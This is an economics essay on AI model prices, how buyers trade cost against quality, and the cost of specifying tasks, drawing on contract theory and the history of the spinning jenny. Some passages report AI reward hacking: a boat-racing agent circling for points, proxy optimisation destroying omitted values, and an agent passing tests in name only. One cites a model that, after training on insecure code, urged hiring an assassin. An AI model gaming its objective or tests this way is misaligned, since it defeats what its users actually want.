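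The same data contain good evidence that buyers settle for less than the best. In December 2025 the top model scored over 0.7 on a composite benchmark, but about nine-tenths of tokens came from models scoring 0.6 or less. The models used for programming averaged 0.51, while those used for translation averaged 0.32, the lowest of any category. Translation customers paid 17 cents per million input tokens, compared with $1.40 for search engine optimisation (tuning web pages to rank higher in search results).

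High stakes don't seem to explain who pays for quality, since legal customers paid only 16 cents. But OpenRouter's users are mostly app developers, so its "legal" category may have little to do with what a law firm would buy.

Over two years, the lowest price of a model about as good as GPT-4 fell by a factor of roughly 1,000, but the average price that customers paid per token stayed fairly flat in 2025. On average, then, customers chose better models over lower prices. That average includes both programmers who switched to each new Claude model within weeks and makers of translation apps who saw no reason to switch.

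### The cheap models that buyers ignored

In 2025 many buyers also passed up models that looked both cheaper and better. Nagle and Yue (2025), in *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy*, studied OpenRouter from May to September. Closed models, which only their developers and licensed partners can sell, took about 80 per cent of the tokens and 96 per cent of the revenue. That summer they cost an average of $1.86 per million tokens, compared with $0.23 for open models. Yet open models reached about 90 per cent of the closed models' benchmark scores. In early 2025 they took an average of 13 weeks to match a new leading model on a test of graduate-level science.

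Nagle and Yue estimated that an open model gets 63 to 88 per cent less use than a closed model with the same price and benchmark scores, depending on which benchmarks they included. For instance, the open model Qwen 235B beat GPT-4.1 on tests of science and coding and cost $0.18 per million tokens, compared with $2.00 for GPT-4.1, but GPT-4.1 got far more use. The estimated gap is no longer statistically significant if benchmark scores are allowed to matter differently for open and closed models.

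They then simulated moving all of a closed model's use to an open model in each week when the open model was cheaper and scored higher. Average prices fell by over 70 per cent and average scores rose by 14 per cent. Scaled up to the whole market, the saving was $24.8 billion for 2025. That extrapolation is bold because the OpenRouter marketplace has under 1 per cent of the business, although its customers ought to be more willing than most to switch.

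Nagle told Eastwood in an interview for *AI open models have benefits. So why aren’t they more widely used?* that firms build whole systems around a closed model, and that the $24.8 billion doesn't include the high cost of leaving it. Some firms have reasonable worries about reliability, regulation or security. Others wrongly believe that using an open model makes their data public. Nagle and Yue don't claim that openness causes a model to lose customers, or that the customers are irrational.

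The cost rule also suggests that some firms keep using expensive models because switching saves too little to justify testing a cheaper one. On the $361 GDPval task, a model 87 per cent cheaper than GPT-5 would save 66 cents, and a fall of 0.2 of a percentage point in the acceptance rate would wipe that out. No public benchmark can rule out such a small fall on a firm's own work, and an expert's afternoon of checking would cost as much as the switch saves on about 300 tasks. Much of the $24.8 billion may therefore be money firms spend to avoid testing cheaper models. This explanation doesn't apply to a firm that runs millions of similar requests without review, because it has a large bill and can spread the cost of one careful test over all of them.

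### The bills of 2026

In early 2026 some technology companies treated a large AI bill as a sign of a productive employee, a fad called tokenmaxxing. *Workplaces look for cheaper AI as ‘tokenmaxxing’ fades as a corporate fad* (O'Brien, 2026) quotes Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who thought something was wrong if an engineer earning $500,000 wasn't using $250,000 of tokens. Meta ran an internal competition that rewarded AI use.

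The cost rule doesn't describe an employee in such a competition, who pays nothing for tokens and may get a better performance review by using more of them. Firms on flat-rate subscriptions were in a similar position, because an extra request added nothing to the bill. DigitalToday reported in June that several US suppliers had switched to charging by the token, and that Amazon, Cisco, Uber, Walmart and Meta had begun to cap use or steer staff to cheaper models. Much of the waste that spring is therefore evidence of how people use AI when they don't see a price.

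Uber is the best-known case. It used up its AI budget for the year in four months as its use of the coding agent Claude Code grew, according to *Tokens are getting cheaper, but companies are spending even more on AI* (Rogelberg, 2026). It then capped spending at $1,500 per employee a month. The overrun alone doesn't show that the AI was a bad buy, because a budget can also run out when it is set too low. The cap is better evidence, because shortly before it came in, a senior Uber executive said that the productivity gains weren't clear enough to match the expense, according to *CEOs Now Being Forced to Reverse Course, Cut AI Spending* (Landymore, 2026).

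Bryan Catanzaro, who runs applied deep learning at Nvidia, told Axios' *AI can cost more than human workers now* that his team's computing cost was "far beyond the costs of the employees". This is weaker evidence than it sounds that AI costs more than people for the same work, because his team develops AI, and much of its computing probably goes on experiments that no number of extra employees could do by hand. Similarly, a physics laboratory can spend more on its accelerator than on its physicists, but that doesn't make physicists a cheaper substitute for the accelerator.

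Tech Brew's *AI is so expensive that humans look cheap again* quotes a Goldman Sachs estimate that some software companies were spending the equivalent of about 10 per cent of their engineering labour costs on AI. This estimate is more useful for comparing AI spending with pay. Landymore cites research by the payments company Ramp that put spending by the heaviest corporate users at around $7,500 per employee a month.

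Companies were still cutting AI budgets in the autumn. Bloomberg's *Apple Cuts Employee Budgets For AI Usage in Move to Reduce Spending* (2026) reports that Apple lowered the daily limit for some engineers from $300 to $200 in October and planned further cuts. *Apple cuts engineers’ daily AI budgets as it reins in spending* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the limit may fall to $100. Even so, $200 a day is about $4,200 in a working month, nearly three times Uber's cap. Apple evidently still thinks some engineers can use that much AI profitably, but no longer the $6,300 a month that the old limit allowed.

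### Why the bill rises as the price falls

A firm's AI bill is the price per token times the number of tokens per task times the number of tasks. Only the price per token has been falling. Suppose a programmer used to ask a chatbot 20 questions a day, at 2,000 tokens each, and now gives an agent ten jobs a day, at 400,000 tokens each. The agent uses more tokens because it reads files, runs tests, and starts again when they fail. Daily use rises from 40,000 tokens to four million, so even if the price per token halves, the bill is 50 times as high.

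Rogelberg reports an estimate by the consultants Bain that token costs halved between December 2024 and December 2025 while consumption grew by 450 per cent, which implies a bill about 2.75 times as large. Bain's analysts give several reasons: firms upgrade to the newest model instead of paying less for the old one, agents use more tokens per request, and people hand over bigger jobs once they believe the AI can do them.

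Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, calls this the Jevons paradox. In 1865 the economist William Stanley Jevons observed that Britain burned more coal after James Watt's steam engine made its use more efficient. Strictly, the paradox requires the lower price itself to increase use enough to raise total spending, which means a price elasticity more negative than −1.

The estimates from Demirer and colleagues make it doubtful that this is the main reason AI bills have risen. Even with their highest elasticity, which overstates the response of the whole market, halving the price would raise consumption by only about 116 per cent, compared with Bain's figure of 450 per cent. Firms may respond more strongly over a year than over a few days, which would explain some of the gap. But most of the rest probably comes from new model capabilities, plus some tokenmaxxing. If so,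 those capabilities account for more of the growth in AI spending than lower prices do.

### Moving work to cheaper models

Once their bills were large, buyers started to look at the cheap models they had ignored. Demirer and colleagues put open models' share of OpenRouter tokens at about 25 per cent in December 2025, and the investor Tunguz put it at 69 per cent by June 2026. Chinese developers make many of the leading open models. Quartz (2026) reported that Chinese models' share of the tokens US companies used on OpenRouter rose from 4.5 per cent in the first half of 2025 to over 30 per cent in every week from early February 2026. By the summer the share was roughly 60 per cent, according to eWeek's *Chinese AI Models Capture 60% of U.S. Business Token Usage on OpenRouter*.

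Prices differ widely between models. In July, Fortune (2026) gave the price of a million output tokens as $50 for Anthropic's Fable, $15 for the Chinese model Kimi K3 and $0.87 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The Decoder's *Chinese AI models regularly pass 30 percent on OpenRouter* reports that the start-up Lindy moved all its traffic from Claude to DeepSeek, and that its chief executive told CNBC this saves millions. The food delivery company DoorDash sends what its technology chief calls "lower-level work" to Kimi and says that the results are both better and cheaper.

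OpenRouter's figures exaggerate the change, however, because the service is designed for switching between models. Token shares also overstate how much is spent on cheap models. At the average prices for open and closed models in summer 2025, a 60 per cent share of tokens would be only about 16 per cent of spending. Ramp's records of what its business customers buy show a much smaller shift. Fortune (2026) reported in August that 6.1 per cent of the firms paying for AI were paying for platforms that serve open models, up from 4.5 per cent in January, and that Anthropic and OpenAI still dominated. News reports had listed Airbnb among the companies adopting Chinese models, but *China's cheap AI flood* (Cheng, 2026) quotes Airbnb's reply that its AI "primarily runs on U.S.-native models".

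Many firms now use several grades of model and let software called a *router* choose between them. The router sends each request to the cheapest model that it predicts will do the job, so a request to summarise an email goes to a small model and a difficult bug goes to a large one. OpenRouter's customers set their preference on a scale from cost to quality. Its router picks Google's inexpensive Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite about a third of the time and GPT-5.5 about a tenth of the time, according to 潘 in *当AI账单失控，模型路由器成为企业降本新宠*, a Chinese news report on routers.

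According to the same report, the builder McCarthy cut its token use by 60 per cent in a year with a tool from the software company Palantir that also rewrites prompts and blocks duplicate requests. Palantir cites a task on which a smaller model cut the computing cost by 97 per cent. In November, Blake (2026) reported in *AI Spending Cuts Hit Apple and Big Tech Engineers* that AT&T had cut the cost of some advanced tasks by up to 56 per cent through routing. The company wants to raise the share of its AI work done by open models from 40 per cent to between 60 and 70 per cent.

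These are the best results from companies that sell routers or are pleased with them, and a figure given as "up to" is a maximum. The figure from Cognition, which makes coding agents, may be more typical. It says its router matches Claude Fable 5 on a coding benchmark for 35 per cent less. A router, like a buyer, also has to choose a model before anyone can tell whether the result will be adequate. Shriyash Upadhyay, who founded the router company Martian, admits that it is hard to predict the best model from a user's first prompt, and that routers with impressive benchmark scores don't always do as well in practice.

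### Buyers who accepted worse work

Choosing between two models matters fairly little compared with choosing between a model and a person, where the price difference is far larger and the quality difference may be easier to see.

Many buyers of translation have chosen machines over human translators. Frey and Llanos-Paredes (2025), in *Lost in Translation*, compared local labour markets in the United States from 2010 to 2023. For each additional percentage point of growth in Google Translate use, the number of translators' jobs grew by about 0.7 percentage points less. They estimate that the growth in its use prevented about 28,000 translation jobs from being created. Most of that period was before ChatGPT, when machine translation was noticeably clumsier than it is now, so these buyers were accepting worse work because it was free or nearly free.

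Evidence since then comes more from translators themselves. In a January 2024 survey by the Society of Authors, a British trade union, 36 per cent of translators said they had already lost work to generative AI, and 43 per cent said it had reduced the value of their income. People who have lost work are more likely to answer such a survey, so the true shares may be lower. Pay can also fall without any job disappearing, because agencies increasingly send translators a machine's draft to correct and usually pay less per word for this than for translating from scratch. If the draft is bad, the translator does nearly the same work at the lower rate, so part of the saving from using the machine comes from the translator's lower pay.

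The Swedish payments company Klarna went further with customer service and then partly reversed course. In February 2024 it announced that an AI assistant had handled two-thirds of its chats in its first month, work it said was equal to that of 700 full-time agents. It also said that customers were as satisfied with the assistant as with people, and that their problems were solved in under two minutes instead of 11. In May 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, said in an interview that Klarna had given cost too much weight and that the result was "lower quality". The company began hiring people again so that customers could always reach a person.

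Klarna kept its AI assistant, although newspapers often describe the firm as having given up on AI. By November 2025 it estimated that the assistant did the work of 853 agents. Klarna changed its standard for what was good enough in the minority of difficult cases, such as when a customer has been charged twice and is getting angry. Its first figures were averages, which can look excellent even when those customers are served badly.

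Whether AI output is good enough also depends on what people compare it with, as dubbing shows. In March 2025 Amazon began using AI to help dub Prime Video films and series that, it said, would not otherwise have been dubbed. Almost any intelligible dub is better than none. But when AI-generated English voices appeared on several anime series late that year, viewers compared them with professional voice acting and complained loudly that they sounded flat. Amazon took English dubs down within days.

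### A machine that did better than people expected

Buyers can also make the opposite mistake of continuing to pay people when AI would do better. For *Voice AI in Firms*, Jabarian and Henkel (2025) ran an experiment with a recruitment company hiring for customer service jobs in the Philippines. They randomly assigned 70,000 applicants to an interview with a human recruiter, an interview with an AI voice agent, or a choice between the two. Human recruiters then decided whom to hire after reviewing each applicant's interview and standardised test.

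Applicants whom the AI interviewed got 12 per cent more job offers. They were 18 per cent more likely to start a job and 17 per cent more likely to be in it a month later. If the AI had merely made weak candidates look good, more of them should have left or lost the job early. The transcripts suggest that these applicants did better because the AI drew out more of the information that matters for hiring. Of the applicants who could choose, 78 per cent chose the AI.

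The company saved the hours recruiters would have spent conducting the AI interviews, and it also got better hires. It still had to pay people to review the results. Professional recruiters had told the researchers beforehand that they expected the AI to do worse. A company that trusted its own experts would therefore have rejected a tool that was both cheaper and better, while Klarna trusted its averages and bought too much AI. The interviews were short, fairly standard, and for entry-level jobs, where asking every question every time is a large part of interviewing well, so they provide little evidence about using AI to hire a finance director.

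### When price decides

A low price can't make up for AI work that isn't good enough. Epoch AI wouldn't have accepted the models' work in its tests even if the models had been free. Lower costs can still tempt a firm to use AI before it is quite good enough, as Klarna found, but customers can pressure the firm to reverse that decision.

When several models are good enough, price matters more if the AI bill is large relative to the cost of the human work involved. On the GDPval tasks the AI bill is tiny, so price hardly matters. But an engineer who costs a firm $15,000 a month might use $7,500 of AI, as the heaviest users do. A model that is 87 per cent cheaper would then save the firm over $6,500 a month. The firm would gain from switching even if the engineer got 40 per cent less done, provided that the engineer's work is worth about what it costs.

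The firm with the pressure washers pays €5 to have its manual translated, so looking for the cheapest model isn't worth the effort. It should use whichever model leaves its staff the fewest pages to correct. A company that translates millions of product reviews a day, with nobody checking them, should compare prices.

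## Why is it costly to say exactly what you want?

The pressure washer firm spent six hours preparing a glossary and instructions for a model that may well know more German than anyone at the firm. This was partly because people can't put everything they know into words. Even when they can, writing it all down often takes more work than it saves. Sometimes they also haven't decided what they want yet.

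### Knowing more than you can tell

Polanyi wrote that people know more than they can tell. One of his examples was driving, which nobody learns from the theory of the motor car. Autor (2014), in *Polanyi's Paradox and the Shape of Employment Growth*, used the idea to explain which work computers had taken over. Payroll suits computers because clerks already followed rules that someone could write out. Most people can organise a closet without training, but nobody could write a program to do it. Cheaper computing didn't solve that problem, even though Autor cites an estimate that the cost of a standard set of computations has fallen at least 1.7 trillion-fold since people did them by hand.

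Autor describes two ways around the problem. One is environmental control, also called task redesign. In its account of Autor's argument, the technology think tank IEET gives the example of Amazon's Kiva robots, which work in warehouses laid out to suit them.

The other way is machine learning, in which people supply examples and the software infers the rules. *Prediction, Judgment, and Complexity* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2019) gives the example of recognising faces. People recognise a familiar face easily but would struggle to explain how, so a programmer has no rules to write down. Given enough photographs with names attached, a machine can learn which patterns go with which name.

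Machine learning has largely solved the German half of the firm's problem, since nobody at the firm has to explain German grammar to the model. Polanyi was describing skill, or knowing *how* to do something, and a model can learn the skill of writing German from millions of examples. But very few examples show what this firm wants from this manual.

Polanyi's paradox therefore explains the limits of older automation better than it explains the six hours. Much of what the firm has to tell the model is easy to put into words once somebody thinks of it. Thinking of it is the hard part, and economists have studied that difficulty mostly in contracts.

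### How complete should the instructions be?

Bajari and Tadelis (2001), in *Incentives versus Transaction Costs*, modelled the problem with the private construction industry in mind. Before work starts, the buyer of a building decides how detailed a design to pay for. A more detailed design costs more upfront but reduces the number of changes that the buyer and the builder have to renegotiate later.

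*Auctions Versus Negotiations in Procurement* (Bajari, McMillan and Tadelis, 2003) gives a simplified version of the model. The design's completeness, τ, is the probability that it covers whatever comes up during construction. The project's complexity, *T*, can stand for the number of instructions needed to describe the building fully. Writing the design costs *d*(τ, *T*), which rises with both, and each increase in completeness costs more on a more complex project.

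The buyer chooses how to pay as well. Under a fixed-price contract, the builder keeps any savings and so builds cheaply, but haggles over every change. Under a cost-plus contract, the buyer reimburses the builder's costs and adds a fee. The builder then has less reason to economise, but changes cause less trouble. The buyer's expected gain is

τ × *v* + (1 − τ) × *v′* − *c* − *d*(τ, *T*)

where *v* is the value of the building if the design needs no changes, *v′* is its lower value after a change, and *c* is the cost of construction. Both *v′* and *c* are lower under a fixed price. With either contract, the buyer should keep adding detail until the next bit of completeness costs as much as it saves.

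In an invented example, a warehouse and a laboratory each cost €100,000 to build under a fixed-price contract and €118,000 under a cost-plus contract. If changes are needed, delay and haggling cost the buyer €40,000 under the fixed-price contract and €10,000 under cost-plus. A design that covers everything costs €25,000 for the warehouse and €50,000 for the laboratory, and one that is half as complete costs a quarter as much. The table shows the best design in each case.

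| | Warehouse, fixed price | Warehouse, cost-plus | Laboratory, fixed price | Laboratory, cost-plus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness of design | 80% | 20% | 40% | 10% |
| Cost of design | €16,000 | €1,000 | €8,000 | €500 |
| Expected cost of changes | €8,000 | €8,000 | €24,000 | €9,000 |
| Construction | €100,000 | €118,000 | €100,000 | €118,000 |
| Total | €124,000 | €127,000 | €132,000 | €127,500 |

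The buyer should order the warehouse at a fixed price from a detailed design, and the laboratory on a cost-plus contract with hardly any design at all. This is the model's general prediction. As projects become more complex, buyers write *less* complete designs and prefer contracts that make changes easy. (The laboratory's buyer also spends less on design in total, but that depends on the invented costs.)

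Bajari and colleagues tested part of this on about 4,100 private building projects in Northern California from 1995 to 2000. They had no record of the contract types, so they compared negotiated projects, which are mostly cost-plus, with competitively bid ones, which nearly always have a fixed price. Buyers were more likely to negotiate when a project was expensive, large or involved many kinds of work. The researchers acknowledge that buyers of complex buildings may instead want the builder's advice before they finish the plans. Only 18 per cent of the private projects went to open bidding, compared with 97 per cent of public ones, where the law strongly favours it. The researchers suspect that using open bidding for complex public projects wastes money.

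Gaps in the plans are expensive. In five of the six earlier studies covered by one summary, defective plans and specifications accounted for 39 to 56 per cent of changes. In *Bidding for Incomplete Contracts*, Bajari, Houghton and Tadelis (2014) estimate that adapting a highway paving contract costs 7.5 to 14 per cent of the winning bid.

### When the builder is a machine

The firm with the manual must also choose between writing more before the model starts and correcting more afterwards. But it doesn't have to negotiate changes with a model, and running the model again costs €5. If changes to the laboratory cost €1,000 instead of €10,000, the best design would be 1 per cent complete instead of 10 per cent. Contract theory therefore predicts that people will give a model shorter instructions than they would give a contractor and correct it as they go.

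That is awkward for an argument that concludes that people specify more, though less so if corrections count. Telling the model the dealer's name for the lance after the first draft is still specification. The professionals who wrote more prescriptive briefs for AI than for people don't contradict the theory either, because their briefs for people went to colleagues, who already knew much of what a contractor would need to be told.

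The prediction depends on somebody noticing the gap. A builder who finds no drain in the plans has good reason to mention it, because he can charge for the extra work. A model may pick an answer and carry on, and the firm finds out only if someone reads the German text. The cost of a change therefore includes the cost of discovering that it is needed, and checking the manual took twelve hours. Changes also become more expensive when an agent acts on its guesses, especially where firms let agents work unchecked. Once an agent has sent 5,000 copies to the printer, correcting a mistake costs more than another hour on the brief would have.

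An AI model has one clear advantage over a builder, which is that it doesn't profit from mistakes in the brief. A contractor who spots a flaw in the plans may keep quiet, bid low to win the job, and make the money back when the buyer has to pay for the change. Bajari and colleagues give a hypothetical example in which a flaw is worth $1 million to the only bidder who sees it. The model's supplier might still profit from a mistake, because a firm that pays by the token, much like a buyer on a cost-plus contract, pays for however much computing the job takes.

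### Who fills the gaps?

*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) applies contract theory to AI, mainly to reward functions, which score an AI system's actions so that it can learn by trial and error. A complete contract would set the right reward for every action in every circumstance, but nobody can write one. For example, a contract to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200 looks complete, but it doesn't cover what happens if a hurricane destroys the crop or the peas arrive rotten.

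Contracts and AI reward functions have gaps for similar reasons. People can't think of everything, and thinking of more takes effort. Courts can't enforce terms that nobody can describe or verify, and developers can't yet turn some aims into a reward that a system can learn from. People also leave gaps deliberately when they expect to know more later. In one well-known case, OpenAI rewarded a system for points in a boat-racing game, and the system learned to go in circles hitting targets without finishing the race. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield regard this sort of mistake as routine and largely unavoidable.

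Contracts between people are just as incomplete, yet many of them work well enough. Suppose a contract pays a worker for each box carried across a room, and a vase later appears in the way. The worker walks round the vase, although the contract doesn't mention it. Breaking it might mean paying damages, losing the job or getting a bad reputation, and most people would also feel bad about it. Law and custom add the term that the contract leaves out. A robot whose reward depends only on moving boxes has no reason to avoid the vase.

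A general rule against breaking things wouldn't solve the problem. If the boxes contain equipment for trauma patients, nobody would mind a broken vase, unless the patients consider it sacred. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield therefore conjecture that AI systems will need to predict what the people around them would condemn, as human workers do, instead of following a fixed list of values.

Language models have since learned from an enormous amount of human writing, and they can usually tell that someone who wants boxes moved also wants the vase intact. But they can't work out from shared norms what the dealer calls the spray lance.

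In *An Economy of AI Agents*, Hadfield and Koh (2025) still treat the problem as one of incomplete contracts, now for agents whose instructions might be as general as turning $100,000 into $1 million on a shopping website. They leave open when an agent should fill a gap in its instructions and when it should ask the person. They also explain how small errors could affect a whole market. An agent that misjudges its owner's taste buys the wrong toaster, but if millions of agents favor the same marketplace, prices may no longer reflect what people want.

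Employees have interests of their own, so an employer has to give them a reason to do the work. An AI system in principle has only the goal its designers gave it, but if that goal differs from what they meant, the system and its designers are still in conflict. Then, as in employment, rewarding what is easy to measure draws effort away from everything else. A school that pays teachers by test scores encourages them to teach to the test, and a garage that pays mechanics per repair encourages them to find things to repair. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield suggest that designers should sometimes leave out a target they could easily measure.

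### Leaving out something that matters

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, worked out mathematically how much harm can result from leaving something out of an objective. In their model, a person cares about several attributes of the world but gives a machine a *proxy* for what they want, an objective that covers only some of those attributes. More of any attribute is better, but resources are limited, so more of one eventually means less of another. The machine maximizes the proxy, and nothing makes it protect the attributes left out.

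Their first theorem is that if the machine settles on a final state, every omitted attribute ends up at its lowest possible value. If one were still above its minimum, the machine could lower it a little further to improve an attribute that was included.

The second theorem adds a condition, roughly that any large enough change to the world is either impossible or undesirable. Under this condition, the person ends up below any given level of well-being, no matter how low, if an omitted attribute can fall far enough. This happens whichever attributes the proxy includes, as long as it omits at least one.

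Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's example is a system that recommends content online. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. The total value is the sum of the amounts of these four things, and the squares of the amounts can't add up to more than 100. The designers tell the system to maximise only revenue and engagement. The table adds invented starting values and is based on the assumption that none of the four amounts can fall below zero.

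| | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | Proxy | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Best point | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Later | 7 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| End | 7.07 | 7.07 | 0 | 0 | 14.14 | 14.14 |

Optimizing the incomplete objective raises the total a lot at first. Then the total falls while the proxy keeps rising, so someone who watches only the proxy can't tell when to stop. The last step raises the proxy by 0.14 but lowers the total by 1.86.

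Most everyday requests don't come near this limit. A model translating a manual stops at the last page. The danger comes from combining an incomplete instruction with "as possible". If the firm tells an agent to make the manual as short as possible, the first cuts remove repetition, but later ones remove the warning about hot water.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose two remedies. One is to stop the machine from changing anything the proxy omits, so that any gain in the proxy is a real gain. In the example, this is safe but achieves nothing, because revenue and engagement can rise only if the other two fall. It is also hard to protect many things that nobody has listed.

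The other option is for the person to update the proxy regularly, each time choosing the attributes where more resources would do the most good. The designers would start with revenue and engagement and stop when all four attributes reached 5. This works only if the machine changes things slowly enough for people to react and doesn't waste resources. If it might waste resources without limit, the only way to rule out a loss is to switch it off immediately.

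Combining the remedies gives the best possible result. The person repeatedly has the machine move resources from the attribute where they do the least good to the one where they do the most, keeping everything else fixed. Trading diversity for revenue raises the total from 16 to 18, and then trading well-being for engagement raises it to 20.

Updating the proxy replaces one long specification with many short ones, much as a cost-plus contract does. But someone has to track the omitted attributes and know how much each one matters. Community well-being, for example, is likely to be omitted because it is hard to measure.

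### Deciding what an outcome is worth

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume that the person knows what they want but can't tell the machine all of it. Agrawal and colleagues don't assume that the person already knows. They regard recent AI as a way of making *prediction* cheap, where prediction means using available information to fill in missing information. *Judgment* is the work of finding out what each possible outcome of an action would be worth.

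Suppose a bank's model gives a €200 card payment a 10 per cent chance of being fraudulent. Approving it has an expected cost of €20. If annoying a genuine customer with a refusal costs the bank €10, refusing has an expected cost of €9, so the bank should refuse. If it costs €50, refusing has an expected cost of €45, so the bank should approve. The prediction is the same in both cases, so somebody has to work out how much the annoyance costs before the bank can decide.

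Agrawal and colleagues find that cheaper prediction makes judgment more valuable, as long as judgment isn't too difficult. A simple case of their model shows why. The pressure washer firm is considering a new product, and a rival is equally likely to cut its prices or leave them alone. Whichever the rival does, launching is equally likely to make or lose €100,000, and the firm can find out which only by thinking through the consequences. If the firm doesn't launch, it neither makes nor loses money.

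- With neither a forecast nor any thinking, a launch is worth nothing on average.
- A perfect forecast of the rival's prices is also worth nothing by itself, because the firm still doesn't know whether launching would pay.
- Thinking through both situations without a forecast is worth €25,000, because one time in four a launch pays in both.
- Thinking them through with a forecast is worth €50,000, because half the time a launch pays in the situation that the firm knows is coming.

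The forecast has doubled the value of judgment, but better prediction can also make some judgment unnecessary. If the bank's model could identify fraud with certainty, the bank would approve every genuine payment and refuse every fraudulent one, so it wouldn't need to know how much it costs to annoy a customer by refusing a genuine payment. Agrawal and colleagues find that in complex settings, the effect of better prediction on the value of judgment depends heavily on whether it allows a machine to make the decision automatically.

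*Prediction Machines, Insurance, and Protection* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2022) extends the theory. Without good predictions, organisations often follow rules, which means doing the same thing every time. In an example based on the three little pigs, a town requires brick houses because of wolves, and people keep building in brick even after the wolves have gone. Better prediction lets people decide case by case, but each decision requires judgment that a rule made unnecessary. Rules are still better when a wrong decision would have serious consequences, and they help people in an organisation coordinate. The firm might therefore use the same hot-water warning in every manual, even if an AI model could tailor it to each country.

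The whole theory assumes that only people can exercise judgment. Agrawal and colleagues now seem to have overstated the case when they argued in 2019 that, beyond simple experiments, an AI system had no way to work out what people value. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield had already described systems that estimate a reward function from people's feedback on a sample of actions. A language model can also predict that a manufacturer would consider scalding its customers worse than boring them. When people have a settled preference and show it in their behaviour, judgment becomes another prediction problem. A machine has much less evidence to use when people haven't decided what they want, for instance whether the firm should sound friendly or technical in Germany.

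### Programs, examples, rewards, prompts and tests

Which things are hard to specify depends partly on the form of the specification. The table compares five forms, using the manual as an example where possible.

| Form | What people provide | Cheap to express | Expensive to express |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program | Every step | Exact rules, such as copying part numbers unchanged | Anything people do without knowing the rules, such as writing good German |
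| Labelled examples | Inputs with the right answers, such as old manuals and their translations | A style or skill that nobody can describe | A new exception or a change of mind |
| Reward function | A score for each action or result | One measurable aim | The right balance between several aims |
| Written prompt | A request in ordinary language | Facts, purposes and exceptions | Fine distinctions and tastes that people can't put into words |
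| Test suite | Checks that the result must pass | Definite requirements, such as including every warning | Whether a warning is clear, or anything nobody thought to test |

Labelled examples cost a firm very little if it already has them. But if the dealer renames the spray lance, every old manual becomes a bad example, while one sentence in a prompt fixes the problem. Examples can also teach a model things nobody intended. Hadfield and Koh cite an experiment in which researchers trained a language model to write insecure code, and the model then also suggested that a user with marital problems hire an assassin.

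Reward functions and tests spare people from describing the method. Nobody had to tell OpenAI's system how to steer the boat, but the designers did have to choose a score that reflected what they wanted. Tests also become a proxy for what people want if an agent keeps trying until every test passes. For example, a test that looks for the word "Warnung" on every safety page would pass a page with nothing else on it.

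A prompt can be short because the AI model fills in what it leaves out, but this also makes the prompt easy to misread. Adding a requirement to a prompt takes only a sentence, whereas adding one to a program might take days. In Bajari and Tadelis's model, buyers write more complete specifications when drafting is cheaper and less complete ones when changes are cheaper. AI has made both cheaper, so the theory alone doesn't determine whether people will write more or less for each task. Answering that would also require measuring how well AI models perform when a prompt leaves things out.

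## How were tasks changed to suit earlier machines?

When a machine lacks the information it needs for a task, people can either write a longer prompt or redesign the task. Older machines depended on task redesign far more than AI models do. People could give a Jacquard loom instructions on punched cards, but they had no way to instruct a spinning jenny or a tomato harvester.

The spinning jenny, the harvester, the dial telephone and the postal sorting machine each did part of a person's work cheaply, but did some of it worse than the person had. Other people then changed the task to fit the machine. They made some of these changes only once, but had to repeat others for every thread, call or letter.

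### The spinning jenny

James Hargreaves, a Lancashire weaver, invented the spinning jenny in the mid-1760s. A woman at a spinning wheel drew out loose cotton with one hand while the wheel twisted it into a single thread. On a jenny, a sliding bar gripped a row of strands and drew them out together, and one wheel turned all the spindles. The usual model for home use had 24 spindles, but it made a spinner only about three times as productive.

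Allen (2007), in *The Industrial Revolution in Miniature*, calculated whether a woman who spun at home would have earned back the price of a jenny. The machine's yearly saving is

*w* × *Y* × *D* × (1 − 1/*P*) − *m*

where *w* is the pay for a full day's spinning, *Y* is the number of days worked in a year, *D* is the share of each day spent spinning, *P* is output per hour compared with a wheel, and *m* is the cost of maintenance. The rate of return is the interest rate at which all the savings over the jenny's life are worth exactly what it cost.

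Allen's central case has a woman spinning for 40 per cent of the day on 250 days a year. The jenny triples her output, lasts ten years, and costs a tenth of its price to maintain each year. It therefore saves her about 67 full days of work a year in either country. The table works through the sum with his prices. (A shilling was 12 pence, and a livre was 20 sous.)

| | England | France |
|---|---|---|
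| Price of a jenny | 70 shillings | 140 livres |
| Pay for a full day's spinning | 6¼ pence | 9 sous |
| Price of a jenny in days' pay | 134 | 311 |
| Value of labour saved per year | 34.7 shillings | 30 livres |
| Maintenance per year | 7 shillings | 14 livres |
| Net saving per year | 27.7 shillings | 16 livres |
| Rate of return | 38% | 2.5% |

Other investments at the time paid about 15 per cent, so the jenny was a very good buy in England and a poor one in France. Allen tried nine combinations of working time and productivity. England's return fell below 15 per cent in only one of them, and France's rose above it in only one. He estimates India's return at −5.2 per cent, but he had no Indian jenny prices and inferred them from the general cost of capital goods.

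Actual adoption fits these figures. Britain reportedly had 20,070 jennies by 1788. France had about 900 in 1790, even though its government had known about the machine since 1771 and promoted it. Nearly all of the French jennies were in factories that received state aid.

### Preparing the cotton

The jenny's thread was strong enough for weft, the threads that run across a cloth, but too soft for warp, the lengthwise threads that take the strain on the loom. A hand spinner could feel a lump and adjust, but the jenny's bar pulled every strand in the same way. People therefore had to make the strands even beforehand by cleaning the cotton, combing it with wire-toothed cards, and spinning it loosely into a coarse cord called a roving.

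Spinning with a jenny required good cotton, good cards and an extra stage of work between carding and spinning. Lancashire workers already met these requirements because they made fairly fine yarn from long-fibred American cotton. Spinners in Normandy often used shorter, coarser cotton and spun straight from the cards, and their yarn was too cheap to cover the cost of changing. The son of the industrial inspector John Holker, who brought the jenny to France, thought it was worth using only for fine cotton. At Noyon in Picardy, makers of coarse cloth tried forty jennies in the 1780s and had six left by 1789.

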